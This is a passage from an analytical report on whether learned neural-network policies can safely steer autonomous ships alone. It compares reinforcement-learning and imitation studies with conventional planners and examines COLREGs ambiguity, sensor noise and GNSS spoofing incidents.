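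The other ships in these runs replayed their recorded tracks and could not react, so a few of the collisions may be unfair to count against the policy, but most are fair. Pham and colleagues' figures imply that in one area about five in six of the collisions were with anchored ships, which would not have moved out of the way in reality either.

In the traffic lanes and crossings, Pham and colleagues also let copies of one policy steer all the large ships at once, so that the ships reacted to each other. The same kind of imitation policy then collided in 10% to 14% of runs. This rate is lower than in the anchorages, but generally higher than in the same waters when the policy steered only one ship.

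A policy trained by imitation may not follow the COLREGs, because it copies what crews did, including their bad habits, and because an AIS track doesn't record what the officer saw or agreed with the other ship by radio. Pham and colleagues did not measure rule compliance.

### Learned route planning

Choosing a route is a separate task from avoiding traffic, and a neural network could be excellent at one and no help with the other. A learned route planner, for example, might be no help when B appears to starboard.

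There is less evidence for learned routing. Pham and colleagues describe two recent routing simulators. MariNav (2025) trains a policy to route a single ship over a network of sea lanes derived from AIS tracks, with wind data, but does not check for collisions. In 2026, another team trained a policy to save fuel in a simulated Indian Ocean that has no land, traffic lanes or anchorages. As described, tests in either simulator could not show that a route is safe to sail.

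Learning is also less necessary for route planning, because ordinary search algorithms can find the shortest or cheapest route from a chart and a forecast, as the top layer of Eriksen and colleagues' system does. An officer can inspect the result, and under the MASS Code a master has to approve it anyway. A poor learned route would probably be more likely to waste fuel than to cause deaths, provided somebody checks it against the chart.

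### What the reinforcement-learning experiments found

Larsen and colleagues trained their policy for about 4,000 simulated voyages among circular islands and ships moving in straight lines. They then tested it with one other ship at a time, in a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port, varying the angles by up to 5 degrees. In 100 episodes the policy behaved correctly every time in all three types of encounter.

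The score was perfect, but the test was easy because the other ship never reacted and only Rules 14 to 16 were covered. Larsen and colleagues left out Rule 8, on visible and timely action, because it is hard to put into numbers. The result is most doubtful when the other ship crosses from port. The policy's ship is then the stand-on vessel and should at first hold its course, but the other ship in the simulation never gives way. Success in this test therefore cannot show that the policy would hold its course when the other ship was about to give way. Larsen and colleagues also ran the policy through simulations of the Trondheim Fjord, with real terrain and recorded traffic, and it found its way through two-way traffic and an archipelago. They published sample tracks for these simulations rather than success rates.

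Cui and colleagues asked whether a policy trained only in simulation would work on a real boat. A simulator never matches the sea exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. To prevent this, they randomly changed the current for every training run and added small random disturbances to the sensor readings and steering commands, so that only a policy that coped with all of these variations would do well.

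Cui and colleagues first tested the policy in simulation on two maps, a coastline with fish farms and a port behind a breakwater, each two kilometres square. Each map had three fixed obstacles and three moving ones, which followed set routes and did not react. The policy reached its goal in 93% of runs on the coastline and 90% in the port. Those percentages fit 30 runs per map, so 93% would mean 28 successes and two failures. Cui and colleagues do not say how many failures were collisions and how many were timeouts. The policy had its safety layer throughout, so these are not success rates for a network deciding alone.

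Cui and colleagues then put the policy on the 17-ton vessel without retraining it. The boat ran at a fixed 10 knots in open water. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on the computer's chart, but the system also took account of real ships detected by AIS. Cui and colleagues report smooth passages without a collision. A version trained without the random variations weaved from side to side, and a version without the sequence of past observations steered erratically and collided, presumably with the virtual obstacles. These results are good evidence that the training method matters and that a policy trained in simulation can steer a real boat. They are weak evidence about reliability, because Cui and colleagues give neither the number of trials nor a success rate, and they didn't test whether the policy could follow the COLREGs.

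Zhang and colleagues ran far more tests, all simulated. Their boat is two metres long and crosses a 32-metre square among three to six other boats, which never change course or speed. For three seconds in each run, the reported positions of the other boats were two seconds old and much noisier than the tracking software assumed. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy five times by the same method, from different random starting points, and gave each copy 800 runs. On average, 91.4% of the runs succeeded, 8.5% ended in a collision and the rest ran out of time. The success rate varied by about four percentage points between the copies.

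Zhang and colleagues' reward has no term for the COLREGs. It gives 30 points per metre of progress and 200 for arriving, and subtracts 300 for a collision. They measured compliance separately, in head-on meetings and in crossings where the boat had to give way. An encounter counted as compliant only if the boat made a substantial manoeuvre in time, kept a safe distance, resolved the encounter and passed on the correct side. In runs with three to ten other boats, the policy met this standard in 49% of encounters. Adding a safety layer that nudged it towards starboard turns raised this to 52%. So a policy can avoid most collisions while breaking the rules in about half of its encounters. That may work among boats that never react, but it is worrying among human officers who expect a ship to comply.

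### The same encounters without learning

Planners that don't learn can also avoid ships. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Texas A&M University developed with ABS. For each nearby ship, the software calculates a velocity obstacle, which is the set of its own ship's possible velocities that would lead to a collision if the other ship kept its course and speed. It enlarges this forbidden set to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and velocity, and treats shallow water as a fixed obstacle. It then picks the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one.

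In the crossing encounter, A's preferred velocity lies inside the forbidden set that B creates. A can leave the set by passing on either side of B, but the software considers only velocities on the side that the COLREGs permit. A therefore turns to starboard even if its destination is to port. The rule is a limit here, whereas in the reward function it was a penalty that enough progress could outweigh. Provably safe reinforcement learning puts limits of this kind around a learned policy. One weakness of the method is that it assumes other ships hold their course. Another is that if no permitted velocity is left, it orders the ship to stop, which a loaded tanker cannot do quickly.

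Two of the teams tested a planner that involved no learning on the same encounters as their policy. Cui and colleagues' velocity-obstacle planner reached its goal in 70% of runs on the coastline and 67% in the port, compared with 93% and 90% for their policy. They attribute the gap to the planner's assumption that the boat takes up a new velocity immediately. But the policy's safety layer also uses velocity obstacles, so the experiment compares this geometry alone with the same geometry plus a network. They also tested two learned policies that had the geometry or the COLREGs only in the reward. Both did less well than the main policy, and one reached its goal in only 47% of runs in the port, which was worse than the planner.

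Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with a form of model predictive control that takes the COLREGs into account. The predictive controller succeeded in 34% of runs and collided in 61%. It also needed about 300 milliseconds per decision, although the boat had to decide every 100 milliseconds. The policy needed about one millisecond. This speed advantage is likely to carry over to other settings, since a trained network only has to do a fixed number of multiplications. The difference in collisions is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues designed their method to handle tracking errors like the ones in the test, and an optimiser that treats wrong positions as correct will plan its route around the wrong locations.

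Both comparisons favour learning, but both come from teams that were proposing a learned method and chose the competitor themselves. As far as their descriptions show, neither team put as much effort into tuning the conventional planner. A fairer comparison would be with a layered system that has a separate emergency planner, like that of Eriksen and colleagues. On present evidence, a learned policy can beat a simple planner in dense simulated traffic, but it is not yet clear whether it can beat a good one.

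### What the rates measure

The main results are below. Only Cui and colleagues' figures include a safety layer.

| Study | Test | Did other ships react? | Reached goal | Collided | Followed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues | One other ship, 100 episodes | No | Not given | None implied | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues | Three fixed and three moving obstacles, about 30 runs per map | No | 90–93% | Not given | Not given |
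| Zhang and colleagues | Three to six other boats, 4,000 runs | No | 91% | 8.5% | 49% (three to ten boats) |
| Pham and colleagues, anchorages | 21,341 recorded passages, imitation | No | 78–93% | 20–45% | Not measured |
| Pham and colleagues, lanes and crossings | All large ships under the same imitation policy | Yes | 91–97% | 10–14% | Not measured |

These numbers can't be used to rank the policies, because a run differs between studies. It is a meeting with one ship for Larsen and colleagues, a quick trip past several for Zhang and colleagues, and a passage of up to an hour for Pham and colleagues. If each of Zhang and colleagues' runs contained four or five dangerous encounters, a collision rate of 8.5% per run would be only about 2% per encounter.

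The column headings also mean different things in different studies. Pham and colleagues count a collision when two hulls overlap at one of the ten-second samples, so they can miss a brief contact. Zhang and colleagues count one when the distance falls below two metres, which is one boat length. An earlier simulator of the Singapore Strait used a near-miss limit of 555 metres instead. For Pham and colleagues, a ship has "reached" its goal when it comes within 100 or 200 metres of it. In the anchorages, the ship must also be on time but doesn't have to stop there. The rule-compliance scores of 100% and 49% come from such different tests that the gap between them may reflect the tests more than the policies.

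Each team also chose how difficult its test traffic would be. For a 200-metre ship, Zhang and colleagues' square would be about three kilometres wide, with up to six other ships crossing it at once. Few real voyages are like that, so the 8.5% collision rate there does not predict the rate on the open sea. A success rate from ordinary traffic, on the other hand, would overstate the network's skill. Most ships that pass each other would do so safely if neither did anything, so even a policy that never turned would score very well.

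Estimating how often a ship steered by a policy would collide in service requires the policy's failure rate in collision candidates, which are pairs of ships that would collide if neither acted. None of these studies reports that rate for a realistic mix of encounters, in which other crews sometimes give way, sometimes don't, and sometimes turn the wrong way.

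## What speaks for letting a network decide alone?

There are five main arguments for letting a network decide alone. People cause most accidents, a ship that loses contact with the shore must decide for itself, written rules work poorly when several ships meet at once, software reacts quickly and doesn't tire, and a ship without a crew puts no crew members at risk. All five have some merit, but only the one about several ships favours a learned policy in particular. The other four support automation in general, including hand-written software with an independent check.

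### People cause most accidents

If human error causes 80% of accidents at sea, replacing the humans might prevent up to four accidents in five. The 80% figure is decades old (a British research board is said to have given it in 1976), and recent European data seem to confirm it. The summary of the European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) reports a human element in 78.8% of investigated casualties from 2015 to 2024. The trade press repeated this as "nearly 80 percent" of casualties, for example in The Maritime Executive's *Texas A&M Researchers Develop "Smart" Collision-Avoidance System* (2026).

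But the body of EMSA's overview defines the 78.8% as a share of contributing factors. Investigators divide an accident into accident events, such as a person's wrong action or a pump failure, and attach one or more contributing factors to each event. We therefore can't tell from the 78.8% how many accidents involved a human error.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 57.7% | Share of accident events that were human actions |
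| 64.5% | Share of contributing factors that were attached to human actions |
| 50.5% | Share of contributing factors classed as human behaviour |
| 78.8% | Share of contributing factors in at least one of the two previous groups |

The last group is very broad. More than a quarter of all factors are in it only because they contributed to a human action, although EMSA classes them as environment, equipment, or rules and training. For example, fog could count as part of the human element if it contributed to an officer's late turn. The group also includes human behaviour behind equipment failures, such as a skipped engine overhaul, which a network that steers the ship would not prevent.

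EMSA's summary also describes the 64.5% as a share of accident events, which makes human action look more important than it did a year earlier. The comparable share appears to have fallen slightly, from 58.4% in the previous edition to 57.7% in the 2025 edition. The earlier figure comes from IIMS's *EMSA Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2024*, a digest from an association of marine surveyors. The investigated accidents are also not a typical sample, because authorities have to investigate the very serious cases and opened only 1,123 investigations over the ten years, compared with 26,751 reported casualties and incidents.

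Wróbel (2021) looks into where the 80% figure came from and calls it a myth in the paper's title, *Searching for the origins of the myth*. But people are a leading cause of accidents even by EMSA's narrowest figures.

A network that chose the ship's manoeuvres could prevent only some of these accidents. Among the events that EMSA records as happening to ships, loss of propulsion accounts for 22.0%, collisions for 20.5% and contacts with other objects for 14.6%. The insurer Allianz counts differently. MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports from Allianz's annual review that machinery damage or failure made up 1,505 of 2,818 shipping incidents in 2025, or 53%. Better steering would not have prevented these failures, and an uncrewed ship has nobody on board to repair the machinery.

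More seriously, accident statistics leave out the accidents that crews prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews face 100,000 collision candidates and ten end in a collision, eight of them through human error. A network that makes none of those eight mistakes looks like a large improvement. But if it mishandles one in 5,000 of the candidates that crews would have resolved, it adds 20 collisions, and the total rises from ten to 22 even though the network is right about 99.98% of the time. To know whether a network is safer than a crew, we need to know how often crews succeed, which the share of accidents caused by human error doesn't show.

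*Common misunderstandings about the human element*, from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, lists the belief that automated systems are safer as a myth. Its reason is that removing a person from a system also removes part of the error checking. This objection applies fully to a network that is the sole decision maker, because nothing else checks its decisions, but much less to a network with a good safety layer.

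People would also still make mistakes ashore. In *What's Behind Human Error?*, Shaw objects that the shipping industry almost always means the seafarer when it discusses human error, although errors affect everyone in the industry. The people who choose a learned policy's reward and build its simulator can also err. A badly chosen penalty affects every ship that uses the policy, rather than the single ship affected by an officer's mistake.

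### When the link to the shore fails

An uncrewed ship depends on a radio or satellite link for human supervision, and links sometimes fail. When that happens, the software on board decides what the ship does, even if it only decides to stop. The MASS Code calls for people who can always take over, but no owner can guarantee that for every second of a voyage. One could therefore argue that software will be in sole charge at times whatever the rules are, and that it should be the most capable software available.

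If the ship loses its link, the human can no longer intervene, but the safety layer keeps running on board. The network becomes the sole decision maker only if the designer has left that layer out. The software in charge during an outage also doesn't have to be a network. During a short outage, the ship could keep following its approved route while a hand-written planner avoids traffic. During a longer one, it could stop or enter another fallback state that an engineer has written in advance and an inspector can read.

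A simple fallback works best where there is plenty of room. Elsewhere, stopping can be dangerous:

- A ship without power drifts. At two knots, it reaches a coast one mile downwind in half an hour.
- Anchoring requires fairly shallow water, and the COLREGs tell ships to avoid anchoring in narrow channels and traffic lanes where they can.
- A large ship following close behind may be unable to stop or turn in time.

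A ship that stops in the water may still have to give way, because under the COLREGs it is still under way unless it is anchored, aground or made fast to the shore.

In a busy strait, then, the safe fallback is probably to continue to a place where the ship can wait, avoiding traffic along the way. The lost-link argument is strongest here, because the ship needs nearly all its usual capabilities and must operate without human help. The argument supports having a capable system on board, but that system need not be a network deciding alone. A velocity-obstacle planner like the one Patil and colleagues describe could do the job, as could a learned policy with a safety layer.

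A ship has room to stop on the open ocean, but it is harder to get it going again. Torsten Pedersen, who runs ship management for the fleet owned by the French container line CMA CGM, told The Maritime Executive (*AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*) that nobody will want a ship "stuck in the Pacific Ocean without anybody on board". A better network won't help if the ship is stuck because its engine has failed.

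### Several ships at once

The steering rules of the COLREGs mostly deal with two ships at a time. In the crossing encounter, ship A gives way to ship B by turning 30 degrees to starboard after five minutes.

Now a third ship, C, is overtaking A on its starboard side at 14 knots. When A is due to turn, C is half a mile to starboard and 0.3 miles behind. Because C is overtaking, it must keep clear of A, and A should hold its course and speed. But A must also get out of B's way. If A makes the same 30-degree turn and C doesn't react, A and C collide five minutes later.

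A could slow down instead. If it halved its speed at once, it would pass about 1.3 miles from B and stay out of C's way, although a real ship takes time to lose speed. C is also on course to pass within about a quarter of a mile of B and has to give way to it. If C turns to starboard first, A's turn may become safe again. A's best manoeuvre therefore depends on what C is about to do, which depends on what C's officer expects A and B to do.

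No engineer could write a separate rule for every traffic situation. If each nearby ship can be meeting the autonomous ship head-on, crossing from either side, overtaking it or being overtaken, six nearby ships allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, even before counting differences in distance and speed. A trained network doesn't need a rule for each one, because it can learn from millions of simulated encounters and, ideally, act sensibly in ones it has never seen. It might even learn how officers tend to react to one another, which they know from experience but would find hard to write down.

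This is the best of the five arguments for a learned policy, but hand-written software depends less on lists than the argument implies. A velocity-obstacle planner checks each ship in turn, so six ships require six calculations rather than 15,625 rules. In the example, a planner that considered changes of speed would find that A can slow down. The planner's main weakness is still that it assumes every other ship will hold its course. A network could forecast C's movements better, and the planner could then choose the manoeuvre.

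Training doesn't cover every combination either, so the network has to generalise from the ones it was trained on. The test results are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated crowds of three to six boats, the policy did much better than the predictive controller. But the imitation policy that Pham and colleagues tested in crowded anchorages, where skill with many ships should matter most, collided in at least a fifth of its runs.

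### Fatigue, attention and speed

Officers get tired, look at their phones and sometimes leave the bridge. A computer does none of these things, and its cameras and radar can cover every direction at once. PortNews' *Study finds 29% of vessels account for nearly 70% of maritime accidents* describes a 2026 analysis of about 600 ships by the insurer NorthStandard and ShipIn Systems, which makes a system for monitoring ships' crews. Ships that scored below 75 on ShipIn's scale had 5.7 times the accident rate of ships that scored above 85. They also had 15 to 45 times as many recurring lapses, including unattended bridges, phone use on the bridge and breaches of safety procedure on deck.

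ShipIn sells the system that produced the scores, and badly run ships may have more accidents for other reasons. But if the finding is roughly right, it also shows how much safer crewed ships can be, and a network that does better than the worst crews may still do worse than good ones. In a separate group of 250 ships that ShipIn monitored for a year, lapses fell from about 230 per ship per month to eight. An owner worried about empty bridges might therefore get much of the benefit by checking whether someone is there, which is far easier than replacing that person.

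Speed is a separate advantage, and in most encounters a small one. Suppose an officer on ship A takes 30 seconds longer than the network to decide on the 30-degree turn. These are the distances at which A would pass B, ignoring the time the turn itself takes:

| When A turns | Closest distance to B |
|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 1.10 nautical miles |
| After 5 minutes 30 seconds | 1.06 nautical miles |
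| After 15 minutes | 0.37 nautical miles |

The extra 30 seconds reduce the distance by about 70 metres out of two kilometres. An officer who doesn't notice B until ten minutes later reduces it by about two thirds, and one who never notices B may lose the ship. In an encounter that lasts 20 minutes, paying attention therefore matters far more than reacting quickly.

Reaction time matters more at close range. If two ships meet head-on at 12 knots each and one turns the wrong way when they are half a mile apart, they have at most about 75 seconds to avoid a collision. An officer who needs 15 seconds to understand what has happened has used a fifth of that time. A computer could order the rudder over almost immediately, though a heavy ship would still respond slowly. A quick reaction would probably help more often on small, fast craft and in harbour traffic.

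Hand-written software doesn't tire either, so none of this requires a neural network. Even the predictive controller that was too slow for Zhang and colleagues' two-metre boat would be fast enough for a freighter that recalculates its course every few seconds.

A network can also help keep watch while a person makes the decisions. Smart-Sea, a prototype from Texas A&M University, uses machine learning to find and classify stationary objects near the ship in raw radar images. It then recommends a manoeuvre, taking into account how the ship handles and how experienced the seafarer is, and the seafarer decides what to do. The Maritime Executive reports that the researchers have tried it on a 70-metre research ship and that preliminary data support it. Such an assistant could alert a distracted officer to ship B in good time, but people who rely on a machine that is usually right may stop checking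 it.

### Taking people out of danger

Taking the crew off a ship would protect them from fatal accidents at sea, even if the software steered no better than an officer. According to EMSA, 609 people died in the casualties reported between 2015 and 2024, and on average 86.5% of the victims were crew members. Many of these deaths had nothing to do with navigation. In accidents that happened to people rather than to ships, the leading cause of death was a fall after stumbling or slipping.

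The Brussels Times' *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally* reports, using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, that 19 of the 22 people who died on EU-registered ships in 2025 were crew members and none were passengers. Eight of the deaths were on cargo ships and eight on fishing vessels. The MASS Code covers only cargo ships, so uncrewed ships of the kind it covers could have prevented at most about eight of the 22 deaths. Most fishing vessels will presumably still need people to do the fishing. The number of deaths also varies a lot from year to year. Il Nautilus' *Eurostat* (2026) gives 53 for 2022 and 15 for 2024, and notes that these are counts rather than rates adjusted for traffic.

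de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021), in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, estimated how many lives and ships autonomy might save under several scenarios. They concluded that the benefit would be largest for cargo ships shorter than 120 metres, which account for most of the recorded losses of both. The 80-metre *Yara Birkeland* is in this class. This gives owners a safety reason to start with small ships, in addition to the practical one that a small ship usually does less damage when something goes wrong.

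De Vos and Hekkenberg (2020) write that removing the crew lowers the risk as long as the probability of an incident stays the same. They add that designers might then be allowed to meet less strict requirements, making the ship cheaper while keeping it equally safe overall. An owner who chose this would give up some of the safety gain to save money.

If collisions become more likely without a crew, the danger shifts to people on other vessels. Suppose that a group of crewed freighters loses four of its own crew for every person who dies on the vessels the freighters hit. Without crews, the freighters could hit other vessels five times as often before total deaths rose. But five people would then die on fishing boats and yachts for every one who does now. A regulator could reasonably refuse that exchange, because the people on those boats gain nothing from the owner's decision to remove the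 crew.

The crew would be just as safe ashore if a remote operator or hand-written software with a safety layer steered the ship. Saving their lives is therefore a reason to build uncrewed ships, but it supports relying on a network alone only if the alternatives are worse at avoiding collisions or too expensive to build.

### What the industry wants

Some people who promote AI on the bridge reject the idea of replacing crews. Yarden Gross, chief executive of Orca AI, told The Maritime Executive in September 2026 that there will always be a human in the loop. His company sells a system that helps officers keep watch, and he expects it to take over tedious and repetitive tasks, much as automation has on aircraft. Pedersen doesn't expect to see unmanned ships in his lifetime, except in trials.

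Before joining CMA CGM, Pedersen helped introduce Orca AI's system at the shipowner Seaspan, where it went from small trials to 100 ships. His team used the data to study how captains manoeuvred on arrival and departure and to give them feedback. He says safety improved immediately. Some of the risky patterns came from local pilots' decisions, and the data gave Seaspan evidence to raise with them. He also thinks the system doesn't help on a ship whose crew lacks ability and motivation.

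Both men have commercial reasons to take this position. Orca AI's product is for ships with officers on the bridge, and would be harder to sell if those officers thought it was meant to replace them. Pedersen championed the system at Seaspan and has a professional stake in its success. His doubts about unmanned ships may deserve slightly more weight than Gross's, since a shipping line would save wages if it could do without crews. But neither man gives any measurement of how well a network would do alone. Their views are better evidence of what shipowners are likely to buy in the next few years than of what a network could eventually do.

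## Where do learned policies fail at sea?

A learned policy can fail at sea when a rule calls for judgement, a situation is unlike anything in its training, its inputs are wrong, or another ship misreads it. Any fault in the network is also shared by every ship that uses it. More training data would probably help most with unfamiliar situations and noisy sensors. It would help much less with rules that have no agreed meaning or with a false satellite position, and identical copies of a network would still share the same faults. Crews and hand-written software have most of these weaknesses too, but somebody is usually present who can notice the problem.

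### Rules that need judgement

Under the first part of Rule 2 of the COLREGs, nothing in the rules excuses a crew that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. The second part provides for departing from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, points out that a navigator must therefore always follow the rules and must also deviate from them when an accident would otherwise happen. The rules give no distance or number of minutes at which one duty overrides the other, and they don't define ordinary practice.

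Other rules are just as open to interpretation. The give-way vessel must take "early and substantial" action, a ship in fog must act in "ample time", and the stand-on vessel may act as soon as it "becomes apparent" that the other ship isn't giving way. Software needs a number for each of these phrases. Porathe quotes a guide from the Nautical Institute, a professional body, which suggests passing other ships at two nautical miles in the open sea and one mile in restricted waters. But in one of the Singapore anchorages that Pham and colleagues studied, half the recorded ships came within 76 metres of another hull. A developer who penalised every pass closer than one mile would penalise almost everything ships do there.

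The safe action can differ from the one the ordinary rule requires. Suppose ship A is steering north at 12 knots, with a shoal a fifth of a mile off its starboard side and open water to port. Ship D is three miles ahead, coming straight towards A at the same speed. Rule 14 requires both ships to turn to starboard, but if A turns 30 degrees to starboard, it runs aground two minutes later.

A sensible officer would probably hold A's course, slow down and call D on the radio, because D's turn to starboard is enough to keep the ships apart. Turning to port would take A into the same open water that D is about to enter.

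We can score A's options with the reward from the earlier crossing example, which gave 10 points per mile of progress and subtracted up to 20 for passing within two miles, 10 for breaking a rule and 100 for a collision. Suppose a grounding also loses 100 points, turns take no time, and A keeps its speed for up to 15 minutes.

| A's manoeuvre | If D holds its course | If D turns 30 degrees to starboard |
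|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees to starboard | Aground: −97 | Aground: −97 |
| Hold course | Collision: −115 | Passes at 0.8 miles: 8 |
| 30 degrees to port | Passes at 0.8 miles: 4 | Collision: −115 |

What the policy learns depends on how D behaves in the simulator. In the main tests by Larsen, Cui and Zhang and their colleagues, the other ships never reacted. If A's policy trained against such ships, it would learn to turn to port, and would then collide with a real ship that turned as Rule 14 requires. If D always obeyed the rule in training, the policy would learn to hold its course without practising against a D that does nothing. The simulator needs both kinds of ship, in roughly realistic proportions, and A's policy needs to be able to slow the ship down while it is unclear which kind D is.

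Raising the penalty for breaking a rule would not help. If it were 120 points instead of 10, running aground would score better than holding course. An engineer could add an exception for shoals, but would then need others for ice, wrecks, divers and so on.

The best argument for learned policies is that learning suits vague rules better than hand-written code does. Porathe suggests studying AIS data from a particular area to learn what counts there as early or substantial action. This could also capture local customs, some of which contradict the COLREGs. An officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that the ferry always kept out of everyone's way because it was fast and manoeuvrable. A policy trained on local tracks could learn to predict this, whereas a program based on the rules would predict that the ferry would hold its course whenever it was the stand-on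 vessel.

However, tracks show what ships did but not why. *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* (Clement, Dubromel and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine learning does not provide the meaning of the rules or the possible ways of breaking them in a given situation. It proposes combining machine learning with software that explicitly represents the concepts in the COLREGs. It is a position paper that sets out a research plan, so it does not show that the combination works.

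Fog makes the problem worse because Rule 19 replaces the usual give-way and stand-on duties when ships cannot see each other. An autonomous ship with radar and infrared cameras may detect a vessel that no human eye could see, or it may be in clear air while the other vessel is inside a fog bank. Porathe suggests a fairly simple engineering fix, which is to compare the radar and camera images. If a ship shows up on radar but not on the daylight camera, Rule 19 probably applies.

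More data could therefore teach a policy local habits and give it practice with exceptions such as A's shoal, but it could not settle what "ample time" means. Porathe thinks the rules have to stay general and open to interpretation by maritime courts, so nobody knows the right answer in a disputed case until after the accident.

### Unfamiliar situations

A neural network produces an output for any input in the right format, including one that resembles nothing in its training data. A policy that chooses between several headings typically calculates a score $z$ for each and turns the scores into probabilities:

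$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose only two options are realistic, holding course and turning to starboard. When a ferry approaches at 20 knots, holding course scores 2 points higher, and the formula gives it a probability of 88%. Now suppose a ferry approaches at 40 knots, when no ship in training went faster than 20. The outputs of many common networks continue in roughly straight lines beyond the training data, so the gap might grow to 4 points and the probability to 98%. The policy looks more certain in a situation it has never seen because the probability depends only on the gap between scores, not on how familiar the situation is.

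A long tow is another example. A tug may pull a barge several hundred metres behind it on a cable that lies partly under water. Larsen and colleagues' policy receives sector readings, in which the tug and barge would look like two separate obstacles with a wide passage between them. Even an officer who has only read about such tows would know from the tug's lights or signal shapes that the cable blocks the passage.

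Rare situations can account for most of the risk even if a policy handles ordinary traffic almost perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters and in one of every 100 unusual ones, and that 1% of encounters are unusual. In a million encounters, it fails about ten times in ordinary traffic and 100 times in unusual situations. Making it perfect in ordinary traffic would only reduce the total from about 110 failures to 100.

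Collecting more ordinary data is therefore an inefficient way to reduce the risk. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 encounters, a developer needs about ten million encounters to get 100 examples. Recorded tracks also come mostly from crews who stayed out of trouble, so they contain few examples of how to get out of it. Clement and colleagues say it is often impractical to generate enough training examples for every relevant scenario. They add that a vehicle that acts to avoid a crash only 90% of the time may be acceptable in academic work but not in real situations.

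A simulator helps because engineers can make rare situations as common as they like. They can put a tow in every tenth encounter, or vary the current at random, as Cui and colleagues did before their sea trials. This probably works well for any situation that engineers have thought of and can simulate realistically. It helps much less with situations nobody thought of, which may account for most of the remaining failures after a long development programme.

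An owner can also keep the ship away from complicated waters. For example, a policy that fails when it meets a tow is less dangerous on a route where tows are rare. Software could try to recognise unfamiliar inputs during the voyage, but a warning helps only if something other than the network then takes over.

Officers also meet unfamiliar situations, and some react badly. But they have general knowledge to draw on, such as what a cable is and why a ship might be drifting. They can also slow down and ask someone by radio, but a policy that outputs only rudder and thrust can't use the radio.

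### Noisy sensors and missing boats

Inputs can be wrong in several ways, and random noise is the easiest to train for. In *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to set the rudder of a simulated container ship so that it avoided a single fixed obstacle. The ship measured distances with LIDAR, which times the reflections of laser pulses. The policy was trained on these distances with random errors added, and it also received a number for how noisy they were.

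During training, the variance of the noise ranged from zero to 25 square metres, a typical error of up to five metres. The trained policy steered more cautiously as the noise increased. When the ship was closest to the obstacle according to its sensor, the policy set the rudder at about 6 degrees without noise and about 8 degrees with the maximum noise, and the ship made a wider detour.

Lee and colleagues then raised the noise variance above the maximum used in training. The policy stayed within their limits until the variance was 132% above that maximum. It then began to stray from its path by more than half the ship's breadth before it reached the obstacle, but it still met the collision-avoidance requirement. A second policy, trained without the noise level as an input, failed that requirement at 76% above the maximum. It made almost the same manoeuvre however noisy the readings were.

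This is encouraging, since it shows that a policy can cope with conditions somewhat worse than those in its training. The percentages are for variance, which is the square of the error, so the error itself grew by a smaller percentage. The typical error rose from 5 metres to about 7.6 metres for the first policy and about 6.6 metres for the second.

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues changed the actual noise and the reported noise level separately, and found that the size of the manoeuvre depended mainly on the reported level. If rain blurred the LIDAR but the software still reported low noise, the policy would make the smaller detour it makes in clear weather. The noise estimate therefore has to be reliable too.

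The noise in these tests also scattered evenly around the true distance, so errors tended to cancel out over many readings. Boats missing from the data altogether are a different problem, and small leisure craft often carry no AIS transmitter. Pham and colleagues' policy relied on AIS data for the ships around it, so a kayak without AIS would appear neither in its training data nor in its inputs at sea. The ship would need radar or cameras that detect the kayak, and a policy trained with those sensors, because more AIS records would still leave the kayak out.

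Such boats are common where autonomous ships have started operating. Porathe describes the *Yara Birkeland*'s home waters in southern Norway as a complex archipelago with many ships carrying gas and other hazardous cargo and, in summer, many small leisure craft and kayaks. In 2015, the local traffic centre intervened 623 times to ask ships to deviate from their planned route.

### False positions from satellites

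Most ships get their position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* summarises a Royal Institute of Navigation report that distinguishes two kinds of interference. Jamming drowns the satellite signals in noise, so the receiver can't calculate a position. Spoofing sends the receiver false signals, so it reports a wrong position that looks genuine.

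Spoofing is probably more dangerous for a network than losing its position signal, because software can easily detect a missing position and enter a fallback state, but it processes a plausible false position as normal input. In the crossing encounter between ships A and B, suppose spoofing places A one mile west of its true position. A's software uses B's correct position from AIS and calculates that the ships will pass 0.7 miles apart, when they are actually on a collision course. Radar would still show B getting closer on a steady bearing, so the policy might avoid the collision if it was trained to trust radar over the calculated passing distance when the two disagree.

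On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the tracking company Pole Star Global found evidence that counterfeit signals had put false positions into the ship's navigation system. gCaptain quotes a Pole Star analyst who calls the interference jamming but describes spoofing, with fake signals that misled the crew about their position. The ship's operator, MSC, has not publicly confirmed this. The explanation is plausible, and several outside analysts agree, but it rests on tracking data, not an official investigation.

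Inside GNSS also mentions ships in the region whose reported positions jumped by as much as 6,300 kilometres. Any competent software would reject such a jump. A false position that drifts from the true one by a few metres a minute is much harder to notice, and near a reef it may be enough to ground the ship.

GPS interference near an accident doesn't prove that the interference caused it. On 17 June 2025, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports active GPS interference in the area at the time, and Lloyd's List reports that it had affected *Front Eagle*'s AIS more than 24 hours earlier. But according to Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*, the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement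 by one of the ships, based on preliminary information, and did not link the collision to the interference.

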